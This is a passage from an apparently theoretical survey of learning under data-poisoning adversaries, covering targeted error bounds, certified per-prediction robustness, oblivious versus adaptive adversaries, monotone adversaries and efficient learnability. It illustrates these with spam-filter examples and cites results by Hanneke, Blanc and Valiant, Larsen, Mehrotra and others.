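This learner splits the sample into √(bn) blocks and trains one hypothesis on each. With a million examples and b = 100, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, and the adversary can corrupt at most 100 of the blocks. For the ten senders, a clean block lacks a given sender with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Nearly all of the at least 9,900 clean hypotheses therefore vote correctly, whichever sender is the target. As n/b grows, the blocks get longer and the share of corrupted blocks, √(b/n), shrinks. If the adversary can also reorder the sample, it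 could change every block at once, so the learner instead assigns examples to blocks by a random function of their content.

The same paper gives an example of how learning can fail when the corrupted share does not vanish. The instances lie on two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, one above the origin and one below it, and the hypotheses are halfspaces, which divide the space by a plane through the origin. Points on the upper circle have one label and points on the lower circle have the other. The adversary picks a short arc around the target and the opposite arc on the other circle, and flips every label on both. A slightly tilted plane fits the new labels perfectly, so the poisoned sample looks like clean data from another halfspace, and a learner that would learn that halfspace accurately mislabels the target.

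Suppose the adversary can flip a share β of the labels, and let σ be any number between 0 and 1. If the sample is large enough for the learner to reach error βσ/6 with confidence 1 − σ/2 on clean data, then for some D its targeted error is at least 1 − √σ on all but a fraction √σ of samples. With β = σ = 0.01, the adversary can make the learner misclassify at least 90 percent of targets in at least 90 percent of samples, even though each tilted plane is wrong on only about 0.7 percent of the instances.

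### An error that grows with the VC dimension

This theorem applies only to learners that are very accurate on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues found that a learner can do much better at a constant corruption rate η if it gives up some of that accuracy. For every class of VC dimension d, they constructed a deterministic learner with

targeted error ≤ 42ηd

for every realizable D and every n ≥ 1/η. The learner again takes a vote among blocks, but the length of a block is now about 1/(7η), however large n is. Since there are about 7ηn blocks, the adversary can corrupt roughly a seventh of them, or at most a sixth after rounding. To reverse the vote, it needs at least another sixth of the hypotheses to be wrong about the target already.

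How often this happens depends on the training method. Hanneke and colleagues use a 1994 algorithm by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, whose average error after training on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1). For blocks of length 1/(7η), this is at most 7ηd. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the hypotheses are wrong about a random target is at most 6 × 7ηd, which gives the bound. Shorter blocks would make each hypothesis less accurate, and longer blocks would leave so few votes that the adversary could corrupt a large share of them.

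Their lower bound has the same form. For every learner, including randomized ones, and every class with two hypotheses that agree on one instance and differ on another, there is a realizable D for which the targeted error is at least the smaller of ηd/32 and 1/100.

The coin-tossing attack shows why d appears. Suppose nine of the ten senders have a weight of just under 2η each, and sender 1 has the rest. When the target is from one of the nine, the adversary can make that sender's labels uninformative with a budget of η, and the learner is wrong half the time on average over the labelings. The learner's targeted error in a large sample is about ½ × 9 × 2η = 9η, or 0.09 for η = 0.01. Under nasty noise at the same rate, ERM's risk is at most about 0.02 whatever the VC dimension, because that adversary has to divide one budget among all the senders it attacks.

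The constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. The upper bound of 42ηd is informative only when ηd is below 1/42, so for d = 10 the corruption rate must be below about 0.24 percent. The vote may also produce a hypothesis outside H. For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that always outputs a hypothesis in H, with the weaker bound 20ηd³.

Together, the two papers imply that a learner needs η as an input to achieve a targeted error proportional to ηd. If a learner achieved this error at every rate without that input, setting η = 1/n shows that its error on clean data would vanish as n grows. By the theorem about the two circles, an adversary with any constant share of the data could then defeat it on nearly every target, contradicting the guarantee. Under untargeted nasty noise, ERM does not need η as an input.

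### When the best hypothesis still makes mistakes

In *agnostic* learning, H need not contain a perfect hypothesis, and the learner's *excess error* is its error minus that of the best hypothesis in H. If a single sender's messages are spam with probability p, the best fixed label for them is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

Without poisoning, a learner can predict the more common label. If p = ½ and n = 10,000, the number of spam messages in the sample is usually within 100 of 5,000. A targeted adversary knows whether the test message is spam, and relabels a few hundred examples so that the wrong label is more common. The learner is then wrong almost every time, whereas random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

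Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. A learner that calls the sender a spammer when no message in the sample is spam fails for p = 0, and one that makes the opposite mistake fails for p = 1. For any other learner, the probability of answering "spam" goes continuously from 0 to 1 as p does, so it equals ½ at some p. Talagrand's inequality, which the √n attack in the previous section also uses, then implies that almost every sample is within √(n ln(2n)) changes of one on which the learner gives the wrong answer. That is 315 changes for n = 10,000 and 3,809 for n = 1,000,000, which is 0.4 percent of the larger sample. The learner therefore errs with probability close to 1 under attack, although the best fixed label errs at most half the time. Deterministic learners can still achieve a bound of the form C · OPT + O(ηd), where OPT is the error of the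 best hypothesis and C is a constant of at least 2, but this bound is useful only if OPT is small.

A random cutoff removes the weakness. Let η = 0.01, and let the learner answer "spam" if the share of spam in the sample exceeds a cutoff drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. In a large sample the adversary can move the share by only 0.01 in either direction, so it controls the answer only if the cutoff lies within 0.01 of p, which has probability at most 0.1. The random cutoff also adds error on clean data, since it may lie on the wrong side of p. With both effects included, the excess error is at most 0.075, reached at p = 0.45 and p = 0.55. A fixed cutoff of ½ allows an excess error of about 0.5.

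Seeing the cutoff does not help the adversary, because p does not depend on it. This is an instance of the earlier theorem by Chornomaz and colleagues that public coins are as good as private ones against targeted attacks.

Their main result gives the best possible rate for general classes. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest excess error that a randomized learner can guarantee is

√(ηd),

whether or not the adversary sees the coins. In the realizable case the rate is ηd, so for ηd = 0.0001 the agnostic rate is 0.01, a hundred times as high. The stated upper bound is 36√(ηd) · ln(e/(ηd)), which falls below 1 only when ηd is less than about 4 in a million. The lower bound is √(ηd)/36 for large enough samples.

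For a finite class of m hypotheses, the learner behind the upper bound picks h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · error rate of h on the sample), where t = √(ln m / η).

This method comes from differential privacy, which studies algorithms whose output hardly depends on any one person's data. For m = 1,024 and η = 0.001, t is about 83. The adversary can change each error rate by at most 0.001, which changes the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(2tη), or 1.18. The learner's average error rate on the sample is at most (ln m)/t = 0.083 above the minimum. A larger t would reduce this excess error but make the choice easier to manipulate. For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to select a finite set of representative hypotheses.

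### Whether the standard is too demanding

One can object that targeted error describes a situation that rarely occurs. A company trains a spam filter once, on one poisoned sample, and then uses it on millions of messages. In the example with 60 corruptions, that filter is wrong about one sender in ten. The error reaches 0.98 only if the adversary knows each message before training begins and poisons the data afresh for each one. A learner can also have high targeted error even if it works well by other measures. Gao and colleagues point out that if the adversary corrupts one example in a thousand, untargeted learning is possible "for practical purposes", whereas a targeted adversary can raise the error of an accurate halfspace learner close to 1.

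The learner doesn't know which test example the attacker is targeting. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* mentions recommendation engines, fake-review detectors and spam filters, which are likely to train on data that users supply. A company that wants a good rating for its own product, or a bad one for a competitor's, needs to cause only that one mistake. A filter with a risk of 0.1 doesn't protect sender 8 if an attacker can choose sender 8 as the one it misjudges.

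Both arguments are sound, because they concern different quantities. Targeted error is the share of test examples on which an attack could have succeeded, not the error rate of a deployed model. It is the relevant number for the loan applicant's bank, and may even be too optimistic, because the definition draws the target at random from D, while an attacker who can choose among many targets will choose a vulnerable one.

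### A guarantee for each prediction

A learner can also report which of its predictions an attacker could have changed. The block-voting learner of Gao and colleagues does this by giving its vote margin. If 9,900 of 10,000 hypotheses vote "spam", an adversary would have to corrupt at least 4,900 examples to overturn the result, since each example affects only one block. Such a certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, since a learner that labels every sender legitimate is perfectly stable but misclassifies every spammer.

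*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* sets a stronger requirement. For each test instance x, the learner outputs a label and a level η_x. The label must be correct whenever the true labeling belongs to H and the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η_x of the sample, even if the adversary aims every corruption at x. The learner abstains by outputting a negative level.

For each of the labels 0 and 1, the learner computes the lowest error rate on the poisoned sample among hypotheses that give x that label. It outputs the label with the lower rate, and the level is the higher rate minus 1/n. If the rates are equal, the learner abstains. This works because the true labeling disagrees with the sample only on corrupted examples. If every hypothesis that gives x the other label disagrees with more examples than the adversary could have corrupted, none of them can be the true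 labeling.

Suppose sender 7 is a spammer and appears 100 times among 1,000 examples, and the adversary relabels only examples from sender 7:

| Examples relabeled | Labels for sender 7 (spam / legitimate) | Output | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | Spam | 0.099 |
| 30 | 70 / 30 | Spam | 0.069 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 | Abstains | – |
| 60 | 40 / 60 | Legitimate | 0.059 |

The last output is wrong but does not break the guarantee, which covers at most 59 corruptions. A user who thinks that 6 percent of the data may be corrupt would disregard a prediction with a level of 0.059. The adversary can lower the learner's confidence, but it cannot produce a wrong answer with a level as high as the actual corruption rate, which the user still has to estimate.

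The paper also determines how many predictions a learner can guarantee in this way. An instance x keeps a level of at least η under every corruption of a fraction η of the sample exactly when all hypotheses that differ from the true labeling on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample agree on the label of x. No learner that meets the requirement on every sample can cover more instances. The factor 2 arises for the same reason as in the lower bound for nasty noise. When each of the ten senders makes up a tenth of the sample, the learner can certify all of them for η below 0.05 and none for η above 0.05.

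The transition is more gradual in other problems. For halfspaces in nine dimensions, with instances spread uniformly over a ball and 1 percent of a large sample corrupted, the learner can certify more than 80 percent of instances. The guarantee is weaker if H contains no perfect hypothesis. A confident prediction may then be wrong, but only on instances where every hypothesis with low error on the clean sample is also wrong.

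## Whether the adversary sees the sample first

An adversary that knows the test example can force far more errors than one that doesn't. It is less obvious how much an adversary gains from reading the training data before corrupting it. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that if an adversary that must commit in advance is strictly weaker, then keeping the training data secret is a partial defense against poisoning. For Definition 4, the question is whether 𝒜_D must include *adaptive* adversaries, which read S before choosing Ŝ, or whether withstanding *oblivious* ones, which commit in advance, is enough. The learner's error is again its risk, and neither adversary knows the test example.

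*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of the difference. An algorithm receives the results of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1 percent of the time. An oblivious adversary that makes the coin slightly unfair hardly changes that. An adaptive adversary counts the heads, turns over at most 50 coins, and gets a "yes" every time. So the two adversaries are not equivalent for every algorithm. But it might always be possible to modify an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary so that it also withstands the adaptive one, and Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that a very simple modification would be enough.

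### One cost function for both adversaries

Blanc and Valiant, who proved the conjecture, describe both adversaries with the same *cost function* ρ, where ρ(z, z′) is the cost of changing the labeled example z into z′. Leaving an example unchanged has cost zero, and an infinite cost means the adversary cannot make that change.

The adaptive adversary sees the sample z₁, …, zₙ and may turn it into any ẑ₁, …, ẑₙ whose average cost is at most 1:

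(1/n) · Σ ρ(zᵢ, ẑᵢ) ≤ 1.

The oblivious adversary replaces D with another distribution D′ before anyone draws any data, and the learner receives n independent draws from D′. The adversary may choose D′ if there is a way to pair draws z from D with draws z′ from D′ so that

E[ ρ(z, z′) ] ≤ 1.

Suppose every change has cost 1/η. The adaptive adversary can then change at most ηn examples arbitrarily, which is nasty noise with a fixed cap. The oblivious adversary can choose any D′ within *total variation distance* η of D, so it can move at most η of the probability to other examples. This is called *total-variation contamination*.

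An oblivious adversary can react to what an example contains. For instance, it may flip the label on half of all messages from sender 7. But its treatment of one message can't depend on which other messages are in the sample.

Other cost functions give other pairs. If changing an instance has infinite cost and changing a label costs 1/η, the adversary can only flip labels. Blanc and Valiant model removals by letting the adversary turn examples into blanks, and additions by putting blanks into the clean data and letting the adversary fill them in. The oblivious version of the additions model is *Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, in which the adversary chooses a distribution E and the learner's data come from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE. Malicious noise lies between Huber contamination and the adaptive version.

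The *degree* of a cost function, deg, is the largest number of values a single example can take at finite cost, counting its original value. It is 2 for removals and for label flips in binary classification. With arbitrary replacements, ten email senders and two labels, it is 20.

### Running the learner on a random subsample

Let L be a learner that uses n examples. The modified learner L′ asks for m examples, picks n of them at random without replacement, and runs L on those. Blanc and Valiant proved that for any tolerance τ and

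m = O( n⁴ (ln deg)² / τ⁴ ),

L′ behaves against the adaptive adversary like L against the oblivious one. For any yes-or-no property of the output, the highest probability the adaptive adversary can achieve against L′ differs by at most τ from the highest the oblivious adversary can achieve against L.

In PAC learning, the learner fails when its risk exceeds ε. If L fails with probability δ under every permitted D′, then L′ fails with probability at most δ + τ against every adaptive attack. The construction also preserves polynomial running time.

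Definition 4 requires only that ε(n) and δ(n) are at most 1/poly(n), so the theorem implies that the same problems are PAC learnable against both adversaries, provided that ln deg is not too large. (If b bits describe an example, ln deg is at most about 0.7b.) But L′ can require far more examples than L. Suppose L achieves ε(n) = δ(n) = 1/n against oblivious adversaries. Setting τ = 1/n makes m proportional to n⁸, so the error of L′ shrinks only like m^(−1/8). For an error of 0.1, L needs 10 examples, while the theorem requires about 100 million for L′, before counting the constant and the factor (ln deg)².

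*Statistical query* algorithms use the data only to estimate averages, such as the share of messages from sender 7 marked as spam. Blanc, Lange and colleagues showed that these algorithms perform about equally well against both adversaries without modification. They also showed that subsampling is never much worse than the best alternative. If any algorithm with m examples can match L's performance in this sense, then running L on a random subsample of O(m²) examples does too.

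### Why subsampling works

In the coin example, suppose the algorithm picks 10,000 tosses at random from a much larger number and counts the heads only in those. The adaptive adversary can adjust the total number of heads, but it doesn't know which tosses the algorithm will pick. The count varies by about 50 in either direction from one subsample to the next, so the chance that it is a multiple of 100 is back to about 1 percent.

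Blanc and Valiant show that, even for a fair coin with η = 1/2, there is an adaptive adversary that no oblivious adversary can imitate after subsampling. This rules out a natural way to prove the general theorem. The adaptive adversary looks at which side came up more often and turns the other coins over to match. The sample is then all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2, and so is every subsample. Independent draws from a single D′ can't produce this distribution.

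However, an oblivious adversary can produce it by tossing its own coin in advance to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". Both are within total variation distance 1/2 of D. The adaptive adversary's success rate is therefore the average of the success rates of two oblivious attacks, so one of them does at least as well.

The proof shows that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to such a mixture of oblivious attacks. To find the mixture, it reveals k randomly chosen examples from the corrupted sample and treats each possible outcome as a separate case. In the coin example, one revealed toss is enough to know all the others. In general, each case has to meet two conditions:

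- The examples in the subsample must be nearly independent once the k examples are known. A result called the *pinning lemma* guarantees this up to an error of about n√(ln deg / k).
- Their distribution must be close to a permitted D′. It is, because k examples carry little information about a typical one of the other m. The error here is about n√(k ln deg / m).

k has to be about n² ln deg / τ² for the examples to be independent up to an error of τ. m then has to be about n²k ln deg / τ² to get within τ of a permitted D′. Substituting k gives the theorem's n⁴(ln deg)²/τ⁴.

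### Tasks on which reading the sample helps

For some tasks, seeing the sample first gives the adversary little advantage. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding which of two known distributions produced the data takes a comparable number of examples against either adversary, after a slight rescaling of the corruption rate. For other tasks, every algorithm needs polynomially more data against the adaptive adversary, which sees the sample first.

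One of these is estimating the size of a distribution's support, up to a constant factor, when D is uniform over an unknown subset of M possible values. The adversary may only remove examples. Blanc and Valiant proved that about √M examples suffice against an oblivious adversary, but about M are needed against an adaptive one (both up to logarithmic factors).

The reason is that the algorithm can estimate the subset's size from repeated values. In 10,000 draws, about 50 pairs are equal if the subset has a million values, and about 500 if it has 100,000. An oblivious adversary that removes a tenth of the distribution changes these numbers only moderately. An adaptive adversary that may delete 1,000 of the 10,000 draws can delete every repeat, and then enough other draws to leave 9,000 different values in both cases. The algorithm then can't tell the two subsets apart.

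Canonne and colleagues had found the first such gap in *Gaussian mean testing*. In this problem, the data are points in a high-dimensional space with independent standard normal noise in every coordinate, and the algorithm must decide whether their mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Suppose the space has 10,000 dimensions and both α and the corruption rate are about 1/100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about a million points against an oblivious adversary and 100 million against an adaptive one. In general, an algorithm that needs n points against an oblivious adversary can need as many as n^(4/3) against an adaptive one.

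The honest points never cancel out exactly, so their sum points in some random direction. An adaptive adversary sees this direction and can add points that lean slightly the opposite way. Each added point looks ordinary, but together they can hide the shift in the mean. An oblivious adversary can't do this because it doesn't know the direction. The adaptive adversary's advantage depends on the task, though. *Estimating* the mean to within α takes on the order of (number of dimensions)/α² points against either adversary.

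Blanc, Lange and colleagues showed that for some algorithms the subsampling method fails unless m grows with the logarithm of the number of possible examples. If that number is infinite, the equivalence can fail. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied learners that estimate an entire distribution instead of a labeling. They call a class of distributions robustly learnable if, given enough data, the estimate comes within a constant multiple of η of the truth. Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2023 that every class learnable from clean data is also robustly learnable when an oblivious adversary adds examples. For a learnable class from that earlier work, Lechner and colleagues constructed an adaptive adversary that prevents robust learning by adding examples.

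Their adversary reverses a removal attack by adding the points that a removing adversary would have deleted from a sample of some other distribution. Lechner and colleagues describe the problem as somewhat contrived. The problem also has no counterpart in ordinary classification with a finite VC dimension, where ERM's guarantee against nasty noise depends on the VC dimension, not the number of instances.

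### Seeing one example and seeing the sample

The gap between weak and strong p-budget attackers seems to contradict the equivalence theorem. A weak attacker must decide whether to replace an example before seeing it, and learning remains possible at every rate below 1. A strong attacker sees the example first, which creates an error floor of p that no polynomial increase in data can remove.

The contradiction is only apparent, because the two adversaries commit to different things. The weak attacker commits to positions in the sample, such as the third and the eighth example. An oblivious adversary in Blanc and Valiant's sense commits to a rule, such as "replace every message from sender 10 with a legitimate message from sender 9". If the ten senders are equally common, this rule moves a probability of 0.1, which is within a budget of p = 0.2. Under the resulting D′, sender 9 has probability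 0.2 and sender 10 never appears, whether or not sender 10 is a spammer. The oblivious adversary removes the same examples as the strong attacker without seeing the sample.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the strong attacker needs to see only the current example to prevent learning, whereas a weak attacker can't prevent it even if it knows all earlier examples in both original and tampered form. Whether there is a floor therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose which honest examples to remove, not on whether it knows the rest of the sample.

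The same is true of the error floors in the earlier sections:

| | Honest examples drop out at random | The adversary chooses which ones drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious adversary | Huber contamination | Total-variation contamination |
| Adaptive adversary | Adaptive additive contamination | Nasty noise |
| Error floor with arbitrary corruptions | η/(1 − η) | 2η |
| Error floor with correct labels from Supp(D) | None | η |

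These lower bounds apply to hypotheses with fixed labels and classes of finite VC dimension, and each is the same whether or not the adversary sees the sample first. The attacks that establish them follow fixed rules, such as always supplying sender 7 with the false label or flipping half of sender 7's labels, so an oblivious adversary can carry them out. The matching guarantees for ERM hold even if the adversary has seen the whole sample.

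Canonne and colleagues checked that their gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries doesn't come from selective removal. Their oblivious adversary can remove honest points only at random, while their adaptive one chooses which to remove, but the lower bound for the adaptive adversary still holds if it may only add points. They thought a gap in sample size was unlikely for classification, because ERM works against even the strongest of these adversaries. Researchers found one in 2026, but it is only logarithmic.

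### Correct examples chosen after reading the sample

Larsen and colleagues study an adversary they call *monotone*. It sees n clean examples and adds any number of others, all with their true labels. It removes nothing, and the learner receives all the examples in random order. The added instances may lie outside the support of D, so 𝒜_D restricts only their labels.

ERM does keep its standard guarantee, by the same argument as against weak p-budget attackers. Its average error is at most of order

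(d/n) · log(n/d),

however many examples the adversary adds. On clean data, the best learners do better than this and reach an error of order d/n, without the logarithm. The question is whether they can keep that advantage.

One of them is the *one-inclusion graph* learner. To label a test instance, it lists every labeling that H allows on the n training instances and the test instance. It joins two labelings by an edge if they differ on exactly one instance, then directs the edges so that at most d lead away from any labeling, which is always possible. If both labels for the test instance fit the training data, an edge joins the two corresponding labelings, and the learner predicts the test instance's label in the labeling the edge points to.

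The learner makes a mistake only if that edge leads away from the true labeling. At most d of the n + 1 instances have such an edge. On clean data, each of the n + 1 instances is equally likely to be the test instance, so the average error is at most d/(n + 1).

This argument still holds when an oblivious adversary adds examples, because it would add the same ones whichever clean instance was held back for the test. Larsen and colleagues proved that the bound d/(n + 1) survives these additions. An adaptive adversary chooses its additions after seeing the n training instances but not the test instance. It would have added different examples if a different instance had been held back, so the instances are no longer interchangeable. With n additions, the adversary can force an average error of 1/4, even for a class of VC dimension 1. For some problems with more than two labels, the one-inclusion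 graph learner is the only known method whose error tends to zero on clean data. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner's error tends to zero on these problems under adaptive additions.

The other learners that reach error d/n on clean data take a majority vote among hypotheses trained on large parts of the sample. A constant number of added examples can raise their error back to order (d/n) · log(n/d). In the proof, the true label is always 0, and D is uniform over so many instances that the clean sample misses at least d of them about half the time or more. Each group of d instances also has a "marker", an extra instance that has probability zero under D. The adversary adds a few copies of the marker for a group that is missing from the sample. A version of ERM designed to do badly then labels exactly that group 1, which is consistent with the data. Most parts of the sample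 contain the marker, so most of the hypotheses make the same mistake. Larsen and colleagues extended the result to a version of ERM that picks a consistent hypothesis at random.

Subsampling could restore the one-inclusion graph learner's guarantee, but that guarantee would be much weaker than ERM's on all the data. Suppose half of 100 million examples are clean and d = 1. Even if the theorem required only m = n⁴, the subsample would contain 100 examples, about 50 of them clean, and the guaranteed average error would be about 1/51, or 0.02. ERM on all the data has an error below 0.0001 with probability 0.99. The reduction loses a polynomial factor, and Larsen and colleagues say they cannot tolerate losing even a logarithmic one.

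### Why the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable

Larsen and colleagues showed only that particular learners lose the clean rate. In all their examples, a simple majority vote over all hypotheses in H makes no mistakes. *Optimal rates for learning with monotone adversaries*, by Mehrotra, settled the general question later in 2026. As Johny reports, Mehrotra proved that for every VC dimension d ≥ 2 there are classes on which every learner has error of order (d/n) · log(en/d) for some monotone adversary. This includes randomized learners and those that output hypotheses outside H. For d = 1, the clean rate of order 1/n is still achievable.

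One of Mehrotra's hard classes has VC dimension 2 and uses finite projective planes. In such a plane, every line contains q + 1 points and every point lies on q + 1 lines. The instances are pairs of a point and a line through it. There is one hypothesis for each line and one for each point. Take a line ℓ and a point p on it:

- If the target is the hypothesis for ℓ, let D be uniform over the q + 1 pairs that contain ℓ. All of them have label 1.
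- If the target is the hypothesis for p, let D be uniform over the q + 1 pairs that contain p. All of them have label 0.

Only the pair (p, ℓ) appears under both distributions. The two targets disagree on its label and agree on all the other pairs just mentioned. With clean data, the learner could immediately identify the true target, since the labels are all 1 under one target and all 0 under the other. But if the clean sample misses (p, ℓ), the adversary can add correctly labeled copies of the other pairs until each appears equally often. The data are then the same under both targets, and the learner can only guess the label of (p, ℓ), which has weight 1/(q + 1).

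This argument again uses the method of induced distributions, but without a wrong label or a removed example. The logarithm comes from the choice of q. If q + 1 is of order n/log n, a sample of n examples still has a constant probability of missing at least one pair. The missing pair has weight of order (log n)/n, compared with the clean rate of 1/n. Mehrotra's lower bound for this class is ln(en)/(30n).

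### Learners that correct additions cannot hurt

Mehrotra's bound describes the worst classes, and there is no penalty for many others. Johny calls a learner *insertion-stable* if adding correctly labeled examples never makes it err on an instance it would otherwise get right, and if the order of the examples doesn't matter. Whatever a monotone adversary adds, such a learner's risk is at most what it would have been on the clean examples alone. This holds for each sample separately, so it doesn't matter how the adversary chose its additions or how many there are. Any guarantee for clean data therefore still holds, with the same failure probability.

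Consider a learner that memorizes the label of each sender it has seen and guesses 0 for the rest of the ten. It is insertion-stable because it errs only on spammers it has not seen, and adding a correctly labeled message either reveals one of them or leaves its predictions unchanged. With 40 clean messages from equally common senders, the chance that its risk exceeds 0.1 is therefore still at most 0.006, even if an adversary reads those messages and adds a million correctly labeled ones.

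This learner is a special case of the *Closure* algorithm, which labels an instance 1 only if every hypothesis that fits the data does. More data leave fewer such hypotheses, so the set of instances labeled 1 can only grow, and it never includes an instance whose true label is 0. Closure is insertion-stable for every class, but it works well only for some, including those that are *intersection-closed*. A class H is intersection-closed if, for any two of its hypotheses, it also contains the one that gives label 1 exactly where both of them do. Intervals, axis-aligned rectangles and conjunctions have this property. For such classes, Closure's average error is below (21d + 34)/n under any monotone adversary.

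The VC dimension alone therefore doesn't determine whether the logarithmic penalty applies to a class. The class of all labelings with at most two 1s has d = 2, like Mehrotra's class, but Closure learns it with an error of at most 76/n. The difference is asymptotic, however. With the proven constants, Mehrotra's lower bound exceeds 76/n only for sample sizes with at least 990 digits.

Insertion-stability does not guarantee accuracy, because a learner that always outputs the same hypothesis is insertion-stable. On Mehrotra's class, no insertion-stable learner reaches the clean rate. Johny's condition is only sufficient, and it is not known whether halfspaces have an insertion-stable learner that matches the best error on clean data.

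## Efficient PAC learnability under poisoning

Most of the guarantees so far put no limit on the learner's computation time. ERM comes close to the error floors, but it requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. For the ten email senders, a computer can check all 1,024 labelings. But there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions such as "x₁ and not x₃" over 100 yes-or-no features of a message, which is too many to check individually.

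The efficient version of Definition 4 keeps the inequality and its quantifiers, with ε(n) and δ(n) both at most 1/poly(n), and also requires L to run in polynomial time. Mahloujifar and colleagues also assume that, given a hypothesis h and an instance x, anyone can compute h(x) in polynomial time. Without this assumption, L could output a description of a very long computation that the user would then have to run.

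### Polynomial in what

The 2017 definition fixes the learning problem and lets only the sample size n grow, which makes its time limit weak. If H is finite, checking every hypothesis against the sample takes |H| · n evaluations, which is linear in n however large |H| is. Searching through 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions therefore counts as efficient. So does memorizing the labels of 100-bit instances when every labeling is possible, although the sample would need to contain a large share of the 10³⁰ instances before the error became small.

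One way to rule out such learners is to consider a sequence of problems, one for each dimension k, and require the running time to be polynomial in k as well. Blanc and colleagues do this with strings of k bits as instances, and their main result on learning under every distribution concerns learners that run in time polynomial in k, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Efficient PAC learnability also requires the number of examples to grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, which the 2017 definition does not. A learner with δ(n) = 1/n satisfies the 2017 definition, but it needs a billion examples to reduce its failure probability to one in a billion. If the number of examples grows in proportion to log(1/δ) instead, reaching that probability multiplies the number needed by only about 21. The difference hardly matters on clean data, because a standard method turns the first kind of learner into the second, but that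 method can fail under nasty noise.

### Finding a consistent hypothesis

Under p-tampering, efficient learning requires little beyond what it requires on clean data. Theorem 22 shows that a hypothesis consistent with the poisoned sample probably has low error, so the learner only has to find one quickly. Any polynomial-time routine that does this for all samples from the support of D still works, because every poisoned example lies in that support. The routine doesn't need p as an input or any changes to account for the attack.

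Conjunctions have such a routine. It starts with the conjunction of all 200 literals (each of the 100 variables and its negation) and, for each positive example, deletes the literals that are false in it. If the labels are correct, it never deletes a literal of the true rule, so the final conjunction also fits the negative examples. It takes at most 200 steps per example. With p = 0.2 and 1,600 examples, Theorem 22 (with q = 0.05) shows that the probability that the final conjunction's error exceeds 0.1 is at most 0.0004.

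Mahloujifar and colleagues call a problem *efficiently realizable* if it has a routine of this kind, but their Definition 18 literally requires the routine to output a hypothesis with zero risk under D, for every D and every sample from D. This is a much stronger requirement. Any problem that met it would be perfectly learnable from every sample, however small. The ten-sender problem does not meet it, because a sample that contains only sender 3 could come from many labelings, and no routine can tell which one is true. The proof of Theorem 22 needs only consistency with the sample, which is presumably the intended requirement.

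Some routines are fast on typical data but slow on rare inputs. On clean data, a learner could give up on the rare inputs and add their probability to δ. Under poisoning, the time bound must hold on every sample, because an adversary may deliberately produce one of those inputs even if D almost never would.

Efficiency can also depend on the choice of H. Suppose the true rule has the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are conjunctions. Finding a consistent rule of this form is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time routine can do it unless P = NP. But every such rule is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most three literals each. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million clauses with exactly three literals, and a routine can delete the false ones just as it deletes literals. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite this example, due to Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, as a realizable case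 in which H is larger than the set of possible true rules.

The same routines run unchanged against a strong p-budget adversary. Their error can't go below the lower bound of p that this adversary imposes, but for finite VC dimension they approach that bound in polynomial time whenever the necessary sample size is polynomial.

This easy transfer fails when the attacker can use false labels. With correct labels, linear programming finds a consistent halfspace in polynomial time. After an attack with false labels, there may be no consistent halfspace, and Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case.

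### Limiting the adversary's running time

Definition 4 does not bound the adversary's computation, even in the efficient version. One could restrict 𝒜_D to polynomial-time attacks, as cryptographers do with their adversaries. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a p-tampering attacker efficient if it chooses each replacement in polynomial time and accesses D only through fresh draws. Such an attacker can't store a complete table of D if that table is exponentially large.

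Restricting the adversary to polynomial time also requires changing the order of the quantifiers. Definition 4 fixes the sample size before the attack, and at a single sample size a polynomial time limit excludes no attacks. For example, an attack could store in advance the worst corruption of every possible sample of 100 messages and do nothing at other sample sizes. It would run in polynomial time, yet at n = 100 it would be as harmful as an unbounded adversary. A meaningful version of the definition would choose the attack A before n and require the inequality only for n above some threshold that may depend on A.

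Even then, the restriction would not lower the error floors, because the attacks that establish them follow fixed rules that a computer can carry out in a single pass through the data.

The general attack behind Corollary 3 looks more demanding. It decides whether to keep a candidate example by comparing F and F′, the learner's probabilities of failure before and after adding that candidate. An exact calculation would average over all possible continuations of the sample. With ten senders and 100 examples still to come, there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the exact calculation with sampling:

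1. Draw a candidate for the next example from D.
2. Complete the sample many times with fresh draws, run L on each completed sample, and use the share of failures as an estimate of F′. Estimate F in the same way, without the candidate.
3. Accept or reject the candidate with the probability that these estimates give.
4. After a fixed number of rejections, stop and use a fresh draw from D.

By Hoeffding's inequality, 10 ln(2/ξ)/ξ² continuations give an estimate within ξ of the true value with probability at least 1 − ξ. For ξ = 0.05, that is about 15,000 runs of the learner. To judge whether each resulting hypothesis has a risk of at least ε, the attacker tests it on fresh examples with a cutoff of 0.995ε, which is why a risk of 0.99ε counts as a failure in the corollary. When p = 0.2, stopping after at most 20 candidates changes the probability of each possible next example by a factor of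 at most 1.000005.

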